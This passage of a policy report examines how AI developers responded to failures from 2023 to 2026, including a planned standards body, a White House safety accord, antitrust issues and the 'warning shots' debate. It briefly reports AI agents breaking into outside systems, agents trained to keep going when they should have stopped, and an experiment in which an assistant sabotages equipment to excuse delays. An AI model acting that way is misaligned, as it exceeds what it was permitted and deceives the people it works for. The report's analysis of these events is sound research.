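The break-ins seem to have mattered later. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the FARO plan's relevance to the Hugging Face incident in late July on the podcast episode *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). By September the fear of losing control of AI had spread inside the companies. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that two researchers who had left Anthropic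 and Google DeepMind had publicly warned that the technology could be deadly, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The three companies had begun discussing a joint body before Amodei's call, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. It is unclear whether they began before or after the July disclosures. Either way, the closest historical parallel is probably Canada's chemical producers, who already had a safety policy and made it compulsory in response to the Bhopal disaster.

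### FINRA as a model

Both Google and Hassabis pointed to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The more than 3,000 firms it oversees fund it and have representatives on its board. It writes rules for them and fines those that break them. Google's other examples included the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid, state bar associations and the New York Stock Exchange, but not INPO.

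Unlike a voluntary AI pledge, FINRA can impose real penalties and is overseen by a government agency, but its record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved it.

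FINRA also does a different job from the main one Hassabis had in mind, which was testing new models before release. The Next Web, citing Politico, notes that FINRA does little vetting of new investment products before they go on sale.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three specialists who include former chief AI advisers at two federal agencies, is more favorable to the FINRA model but describes problems that FINRA never had to solve. An AI examiner would learn national security secrets, and its early access to every leading company's models would make it a target for spies. Companies now decide what an outside tester may see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The science of testing is also unsettled, because models outgrow the tests and change after passing them.

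They propose splitting up the body's jobs and funding them separately, so that companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the definition of "safe". They compare company funding of that definition to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the firms whose products they rated.

### How the federal part fell away

For a few weeks the government looked likely to create a similar body. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for an AI watchdog under the SEC. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Not everyone was happy with the result, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs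 aren't happy*.

Support for the plan then faded. In the week of 17 August, Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed it by phone. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan, but another source said that Trump had called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to change course but wanted anyone Trump appointed to the body to share his light-touch approach. In public, Zuckerberg had argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. The Next Web, which relays Politico's report, notes that nobody has published an estimate of the harm or benefit of a month's delay.

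David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit. In August he mocked the proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He suggested copying Hollywood's voluntary film ratings instead, which he argued had kept the government from intervening more heavily.

A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly questioned new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would go any further. The sequence was reversed in the nuclear industry, where a federal agency already had the power to close reactors when a presidential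 commission told the utilities to police themselves.

### What SAFA would do

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

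李 lists the tasks that the working group had in mind:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

These tasks match the gaps in earlier agreements quite well. A common reporting rule could have set a deadline for OpenAI, which took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The third task could reduce the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in the developers' safety frameworks.

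The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complicated models. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

The group was considering a politically mixed set of leaders. Candidates for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. The group had not yet contacted some of them.

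Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are expected to stay outside the first round of assessments. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models cross a threshold that SAFA would set. xAI, which makes Grok, was not part of the reported talks, and Sacks has said that Musk prefers the film-ratings approach. So Meta and xAI, two of the five frontier developers that this report has followed most closely, would probably start outside SAFA.

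Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has explained how SAFA would enforce its standards. FINRA can fine brokers because federal law backs its authority. SAFA might suspend a member or refuse to certify it, but that would hurt the member only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the certificate. Nobody had reported a launch by early December.

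### The White House accord

Five days after the SAFA report, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed a short document with six of them. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Trump, who had started calling AI "super intelligence", called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

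Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. It describes four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
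2. **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

This is close to how large companies already manage financial risk, plus one clause about hacking. That clause almost certainly came from the events of the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins, and Meta had reported a testing incident in August, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

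Press accounts differ on how firmly the accord binds its signatories. Free Press Journal writes that companies "must" put the layers in place, while Mascellino writes that they "should". "Should" fits the rest of the document better, because the accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalty and leaves possible laws for later. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, a task that overlaps heavily with SAFA's.

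Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks announced the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who had wanted an agency with the power to block models, called the accord "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the break-ins.

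### Dates for the promises

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates. By 3 December, SpaceX had taken xAI's place on the list because it had bought the company.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
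|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

These promises are easier to check than most AI pledges, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by December 31. But most of them concern setting things up. They set no deadline for finishing an audit and don't require the results to be published. A company could keep all five promises without anyone outside it learning whether its controls work.

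The auditors will also start work before a common auditing standard exists. SAFA, which was supposed to certify auditors, has not been created yet, so each company will choose its own auditors and agree the terms privately. Those terms can restrict a review considerably, as when OpenAI limited METR's incident review to one week.

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary, which is more consistent with the accord itself. LaCasse also says that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

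### Other declarations of the autumn

Three further initiatives appeared within a month. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, supported the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google, Meta and the American government did not join. The promise to share alerts is the useful part because it covers governments as well as companies.

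The Dumfries House Principles came in early December, after two months of negotiation that began when King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles. The signatories, who included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are statements of values, and it would be difficult to show that a company had broken one.

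On 30 November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI made the most ambitious suggestion, that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, which is unusual between competitors. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected developers to respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without improving its predictions. This last objection is serious because OpenAI had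 traced part of the trouble with its agents to reinforcement learning, which had taught them to keep going when they should have stopped.

This exchange may matter more than either declaration, because the two companies were arguing in public about which number to use as the threshold for stopping, and no earlier agreement had specified one.

### SAFA and the accord on the five tests

| | Same written standard? | Prompted by a failure? | Outside check? | Consequence for a breach? | Running a year later? |
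|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Planned | Partly | Planned | Not set out | Not yet launched |
| White House accord | Yes, but each company sets its own controls | Largely | Promised, by auditors the companies hire | None | First anniversary in September 2027 |

The accord does better on the second test than any other joint pledge between competing developers since Sydney. It has a clause about models that break into other people's systems, written within weeks of several such cases, whereas the 2023 White House commitments mentioned no accident. Other factors also favored an accord, including the pressure for a slowdown and Trump's wish to show that the industry could govern itself.

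SAFA was only partly a response to the summer's failures, because the plan for it predated them. The failures may have kept the three companies working on it after the White House lost interest, but no public document shows that.

It is too early to call either one a failure. The utilities took nine months to found INPO after Three Mile Island, and longer to give it standards. If SAFA opens by April 2027, it will have taken no longer than that from Hugging Face's announcement. The lack of specified consequences is more worrying. INPO had no legal authority either, but an insurer and a federal regulator eventually backed it. The three companies planning SAFA wanted a similar federal supervisor but did not get one.

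### Supporters and critics

Industry leaders who rarely agree welcomed Hassabis's proposal. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it a good starting point, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But when Politico asked about the regulator plan in August, Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI and Google did not reply.

The practical case for an industry body is that it can pay enough to hire people who understand the models, and can change its tests every few months. Kahn, who has doubts about FINRA, concluded in July that something like it might be the closest thing available under the current administration. His point has grown stronger since then, because Washington would not accept even the version with a federal supervisor.

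Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the pragmatic argument but wanted a clear plan for making voluntary rules mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies comply. Hassabis had at least promised such a plan. Without a government behind it, SAFA has no obvious way to become mandatory, so Bengio's objection applies more strongly to it than to the proposal he was criticising. Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient in September, and in December he urged Congress to create a standalone AI regulator.

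Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. His company competes with theirs, but the worry is reasonable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification, and in SAFA they would also have a say in setting the threshold. To address this, Hassabis proposed exempting everyone below the frontier and putting independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. SAFA's reported plans don't yet show whether it will do the same.

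A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution because people are worried, and that doing so doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The remark carries some weight because three of the Forum's four founders are now planning a second body, partly to do what the Forum has not done.

Critics have discussed the narrow scope of these plans less than their other weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* observes that by proposing rules, Google was also helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. Google's paper put hacking and weapons under the new regulator, and left chatbots and children to existing law with some amendments, such as required protocols for conversations about self-harm. The risks named in the accord are much the same as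 those Google assigned to the regulator. Neither the accord nor the reported plan for SAFA covers what a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager, or sexualised pictures of strangers.

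## Why most episodes led to separate fixes

Of the six public failures between 2023 and 2026, only the break-ins by AI agents led competing developers to sign the same document. The table shows how the main response to each failure did on the five tests. It also lists who was harmed, who was blamed, and how quickly and cheaply the companies could fix the problem.

| | Sydney, 2023 | Gemini's images, 2024 | Grok's posts, 2025 | Grok's images, 2025–26 | Teenage suicides, 2024–26 | Agent break-ins, 2026 |
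|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main response | Turn limits | Pause, then a new image model | New checks and instructions | Limits on image editing | Each company's own safeguards | White House accord |
| Same written standard? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, but each company sets its own controls |
| Prompted by the failure? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely |
| Outside check? | No | No | Partly | By regulators | No | Promised |
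| Consequence for a breach? | No | No | No | Possible fines | Only through lawsuits | None |
| Running a year later? | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Too early | Mostly | Too early |
| Victims | No known injuries | Offended users | Jewish people above all | Women and some children | Children and their families | Outside organisations |
| Who got the blame | Microsoft | Google | xAI | xAI and X | Character.AI and OpenAI, later the whole sector | OpenAI and Anthropic |
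| Speed and cost of the fix | Three days, cheap | Immediate pause, six months to repair | Hours or days, cheap | About three weeks on X, incomplete | Weeks to almost a year | Slow and expensive |

At least eight explanations could account for the separate fixes. None of them covers every case, and several overlap.

### Small harms, quick repairs and disputed rules

Most of the harm may have been too slight, scattered or disputed to alarm the whole industry. Sydney, for example, caused no known injuries. But that doesn't explain why xAI's rivals took no joint action over Grok's sexualised images, which harmed large numbers of identifiable people in public.

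Three Mile Island also did little physical harm. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, although about 140,000 people left their homes. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the chemical industry, Barnett and King (2008) borrow an explanation from the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber. A train crash can kill many people without much wider effect because everyone understands trains, while a small accident with a technology that people don't understand can have enormous effects if they take it as a sign of worse to come. If that is right, the number of victims matters less than whether people expect worse accidents to follow. Sydney's threats were easy to laugh off because it had no way of carrying them out.

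The teenagers' deaths were extremely serious, but they happened one at a time over more than two years, and each had other possible causes. As a result, no single event forced all the companies to respond at once.

A developer can also often fix a chatbot before its competitors have time to meet. Microsoft capped Sydney's conversations three days after Kevin Roose's chat, and xAI deleted a line from Grok's prompt on the day of the Hitler posts. The utilities had no similarly quick fix in 1979, because the problem was how people ran dozens of power stations.

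The industry may also learn little from quick repairs. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a plane crash leads to an exhaustive investigation, with hundreds of pages of data and tests, whereas an AI developer retrains a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong. Their criticism is too harsh on some of the later cases. xAI identified the instructions behind the Hitler posts, and Anthropic restarted its models partway through their original runs to learn why they had carried on. But Microsoft never fully explained Sydney's threat to Marvin von Hagen, so it had no clear finding to pass on to Google.

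Quick repairs can't explain why companies responded separately to the suicides. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, a problem with no quick fix. Competitors had good reason to pool their research on it, but as far as outsiders know, they went no further than workshops.

Competitors may also disagree about what a model should do, and Gemini's pictures are the clearest example. OpenAI and Anthropic still measure political bias in ways that can give different results, and the Trump administration has added its own definition. But the companies did not disagree about sexual images of children. Ten of them promised in writing in April 2024 to prevent such images, yet the signatories are not known to have acted together when Grok produced thousands.

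### Hostages of each other

A company has a reason to help prevent the next scandal if a rival's scandal costs it money, but not if the scandal brings it customers.

American utilities were in the first position. Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews for his book on INPO, describes safety practices at nuclear plants before 1979 as appalling. INPO's founding chairman recalled that after the accident, the utilities realised that an event at any plant in the country would affect all the others.

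Later events supported him. According to Barnett and King, public concern was so strong that regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant by 2008. They also cite a finding that investors lowered their valuations of electrical utilities as a group after the Three Mile Island accident. Other utilities had little to gain from the accident, since a household near the plant could not switch to a utility in Ohio.

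Rees uses the term "communitarian regulation" for the system that followed, in which the firms of an industry hold one another to shared norms. It relies on executives caring what their peers think, which is easier when a peer's badly run plant could force their own to close.

#### Chemical companies after Bhopal

Chemical companies are a better comparison for AI developers because they compete for customers. Barnett and King studied whether an accident at one chemical company hurt the others, and whether the Bhopal gas leak of December 1984 made this harm worse.

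They followed 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries, finding 359 possible ones. They kept 92, dropping accidents that had missing details, hurt nobody or coincided with other major news about the company. They also left out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they compared every other company's share price over the next five days with the price they would have expected without the accident.

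A company that had an ordinary accident lost about 1 percent of its expected value on average. Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3 percent if the accident happened before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent if it happened in the five years afterwards. Their loss was negligible once the American industry had adopted Responsible Care, its joint safety code.

The second half of that finding is less certain than the first, because investors may have forgotten Bhopal by the 1990s. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since Bhopal to their model, and it explained nothing further. They think the companies created Responsible Care because they feared a larger accident, and don't claim that losses this small led them to do it.

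Bystander companies lost less market value when the accident happened at a member of Responsible Care. Barnett and King attribute this to openness, since members gave thousands of plant tours and shared information after accidents. But earlier research had found that members did not cut their pollution any faster than other companies. Investors may have been reassured because the industry explained itself better, even though its plants were no safer. An AI standards body could also reassure investors without making AI safer, which would benefit developers but do little for anyone else.

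Companies outside Responsible Care were protected as much as members were when a member had an accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this free-rider problem, in which the whole industry suffers if it fails to regulate itself, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others. xAI stayed out of most of its rivals' agreements until 2026, but it would still have shared in any public trust those agreements earned.

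OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares for most of these years, so a similar study of AI developers would have had little data. In the nearest equivalent, Alphabet's share price fell after the episode over Gemini's pictures, while indexes that include its rivals barely moved. One event is weak evidence, but this looks more like the chemical industry before Bhopal than after it.

The Gemini episode also best fits the idea that rivals gain from a company's failure, because it helped Elon Musk promote Grok. Users annoyed with one chatbot can switch to another within a minute. When Grok praised Hitler the following year, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic contrasted xAI with other developers.

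#### Whether people blame all AIs for one

The public may not distinguish so clearly between companies. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two online experiments with American participants that tested whether people judge all AIs by the actions of one.

In the first, 720 people read about an assistant at an office with an important deadline. Some read that the assistant was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and the damage disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to commit various immoral acts, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to commit them.

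The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and widened the groups to "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows the average rating of each group. A higher number means participants thought the group more likely to behave immorally.

| Group | After the ordinary act | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
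| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of all assistants, and the difference between human assistants and chatbots was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the sabotage raised participants' rating of how likely AIs in general were to behave immorally by 1.1 points and hardly changed the rating for humans. The researchers suspect that people see AIs as much alike but know that humans vary. Even after the sabotage, participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

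Earlier research had similar results. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants. In those experiments, an algorithm's mistake in a government welfare programme lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

These results seem to contradict the record since 2023, in which Microsoft took the blame for Sydney and Google for Gemini. One reason is that the experiments asked about AIs and never mentioned a company that made Ezal, whereas anyone who read about MechaHitler knew it was Musk's chatbot. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading a made-up story, so the effect may not last.

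I suspect a second reason matters more. Shared distrust does little harm to companies by itself. Each scandal may have lowered people's opinion of AI in general, but other developers still released models and found customers. After Three Mile Island, regulators stopped approving plants, and after Bhopal, investors sold shares in companies that had done nothing wrong. In both cases, outsiders made one company's accident hurt others in its industry. Before 2026, few people had both the power and the wish to do that to AI developers.

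The teenage suicides are the main exception to the explanation that companies acted separately because blame stayed with one firm. By the autumn of 2025, the blame had spread well beyond Character.AI and OpenAI, but the companies still did not write a joint code. They did lobby together against some of the proposed laws. Barnett and King describe how firms can reduce a threat to their whole industry by lobbying together, even if none of them improves its performance.

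### Regulators, insurers and forums

Joining an industry body costs money and exposes a company's weaknesses, so somebody has to make it worthwhile. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King says self-governance will succeed only if stakeholders "reward effective programs and punish ineffective ones". An insurer and a regulator did this for the nuclear utilities. After the Bhopal disaster, insurers grew wary of even harmless chemical operations, and one broker complained that it had given them "an excuse to say no".

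xAI faced nothing of the kind over Grok's posts, and the Pentagon announced a contract with it within a week. But the break-ins don't fit this explanation, because six companies signed the White House accord with no insurer or regulator to enforce it. The lack of outside pressure may explain why the accord has no penalties better than it explains why earlier episodes produced no agreement at all.

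Much of the harm was also outside the scope of existing joint bodies. The Forum's information-sharing agreement does not cover what a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager, so its members had no ready way to warn each other about it. This cannot explain why there was no joint response to Sydney, since the Forum did not exist until five months later. The members also chose the agreement's limits themselves, so its narrow scope is partly a result of the reluctance it is meant to explain. The agreement clearly covers hacking by a model, yet after the break-ins three of the Forum's founders kept planning a separate body.

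Courts and governments acted on harms to teenagers before AI companies had a joint response. A company that expects a statute has less reason to negotiate a code with its competitors. It has even less reason while families are suing it, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the code to show what the company should have been doing. Canadian chemical companies balked at a one-page policy in 1983 for much the same reason.

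This explanation doesn't fit Sydney, where no court or legislature took specific action and the companies didn't fill the gap. Government action can also encourage self-regulation, as it did after Three Mile Island. King also argues for codes because companies operate in places where a given government has no power, a problem that laws can't easily solve. For example, Adam's Law protects children in California, but Mathias Habib, whose father is suing OpenAI, lived in Lebanon.

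### Antitrust

Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk a lawsuit under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) under the act, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

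The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points to two of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

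Some lawyers think the companies never needed an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already offers several ways to coordinate, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that the question was still under debate in mid-November.

An agreement to slow AI development carries a real antitrust risk because it would limit what customers can buy. But that risk explains very little about why companies didn't respond jointly to Grok's images. A customer would struggle to show harm from a joint promise not to generate images that undress strangers, and ten companies had already signed child-safety principles without any apparent antitrust trouble. The argument over antitrust exemptions also became prominent only in September 2026, too late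 to explain the separate fixes companies had made in five of the six episodes.

Antitrust law may do more to explain why agreements between companies were weak than why they were absent. Barnett and King note that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central body from controlling or punishing its members, so self-regulation tends to be loose. Companies planning a body like SAFA would have to find a way for it to discipline a competitor without inviting a lawsuit.

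### What was different in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to the same fault within nine days of each other, and Meta reported a testing incident in August. None of them could easily present itself as the safe alternative, so the break-ins gave rivals less to boast about than Gemini's pictures or Grok's posts had.

Two other conditions changed at the same time. The repairs were slow because they involved networks, monitoring and the way developers train their models. The companies also agreed about correct behaviour, since nobody argued that an agent should break into a government website to research healthcare costs. As in the earlier episodes, the damage was fairly small and no regulator or insurer was pushing companies into a joint body. If those two conditions were decisive, the summer should have ended like the earlier episodes. Six cases are too few to separate the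 effects of the three conditions that did change.

Some direct evidence suggests that the break-ins mattered. 李, summarising The Information, writes that the Hugging Face intrusion made the work on SAFA more urgent. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". But these are journalists' judgements, and the companies have not explained their reasons in detail.

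The process began before the break-ins, because the freeze on Anthropic's models had already given developers a reason to want predictable rules. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the midterm elections, so when the executive order stalled, the industry was left to develop the rules.

International pressure was growing too. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. The next day Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards.

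Money may also have played a part. According to Basu, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and had delayed its own share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions". Companies seeking this much money have an obvious interest in showing investors that rules exist. Barnett and King's results suggest, though this is an inference, that such reassurance can work.

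Rivalry is another possible explanation. A standards body could make life harder for smaller competitors, and some people in the industry told The Information that they worried SAFA would do this to developers of open models. That concern makes sense for SAFA, which would set the threshold for assessment, but it hardly applies to the accord, which places no duties on companies that haven't signed it.

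A chipmaker signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not, even though a shared fault should have brought together the companies that build powerful agents. Who signed seems to have depended more on who was invited to the White House than on the break-ins, which shows how much politics shaped the accord.

I think the shared fault explains the accord's clause on hacking and probably some of the persistence with SAFA after federal support fell away. Politics better explains why there was an accord at all by 29 September. Without the break-ins, Google and Hassabis would still have made their proposals, but the proposals might well have failed along with the executive order in August.

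### The wrong kind of failure

There is a good argument that most of these episodes were too minor to lead companies to found an industry body, so it shows little that they didn't. The nuclear industry founded INPO after a reactor partially melted down, and Responsible Care became compulsory in Canada after a leak that killed thousands. A chatbot declaring its love to a journalist is far less serious. Barnett and King left accidents without injuries out of their study because those accidents did not move even the responsible company's share price. By that standard, they would also have left out Sydney, Gemini's pictures and Grok's posts.

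Some of the failures were also specific to one company. xAI attributed Grok's Hitler posts to old instructions in its own system. A separate fix was the right response because Google and OpenAI had no such instructions to remove, and a joint body could have done little more than tell xAI to be more careful.

I find this argument persuasive for Sydney, for Gemini's pictures and for much of the trouble with Grok's posts. It is less persuasive for the teenagers, because children died and several companies' chatbots had similar weaknesses. It also underrates how much one company's product failure can hurt the rest of its industry. Barnett and King cite an estimate that other makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after somebody poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller. They also cite a study of Ford and Chrysler recalls, which found that General Motors lost more value than the company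 recalling its cars.

An industry can also form a joint body without an accident. Hollywood studios adopted film ratings, which David Sacks recommended as a model for AI, under pressure from censors over offensive content. Grok's images were also offensive, and worse than anything the film censors objected to.

### The debate over warning shots

Writers on AI safety have a similar disagreement about warning shots, meaning events that make an extreme future risk vivid without causing a global catastrophe. Optimists expect politicians and the public to ignore abstract warnings until something concrete happens, and then to act quickly. They usually cite the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, after which governments agreed two binding treaties within five months, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

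In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have already responded to warnings about AI, including MechaHitler and chatbot conversations linked to suicide, with "a collective shrug". They argue that an AI capable of destroying humanity would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any visible disaster will probably come from a weaker system. Developers could then draw the wrong lesson, for example that they need to build more capable AI for defence. They also argue that the COVID pandemic should have led governments to ban the most dangerous virus research, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, but that it did not.

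They wrote this a year before the break-ins, and the response in 2026 went beyond dismissal. But some of their predictions held up. Experts disagreed about what the events meant: the UN panel saw a dangerous tendency in the models, while critics saw careless companies. They had also feared a lesson close to the one in OpenAI's first statement, which ended by inviting defenders to apply for access to its models.

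Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that shocks help people who have already prepared. They give the example of officials who wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it. The treaties after Chernobyl are a more benign example, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

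In 2026, some proposals predated the news of the break-ins. They can't have come from that news, but they fit the idea that a shock mostly speeds up plans that already exist. When the news broke, Google had a white paper and Hassabis had an essay. Nobody had anything comparable for chatbots and teenagers when Garcia sued in 2024, and the companies had no shared draft to take up.

The companies may still write a joint code on chatbots and teenagers, because industry bodies can take years to produce one. The American chemical industry issued the first parts of Responsible Care in late 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. On that timetable, a code could come as late as 2029, although the first audits under Adam's Law should be done by then.
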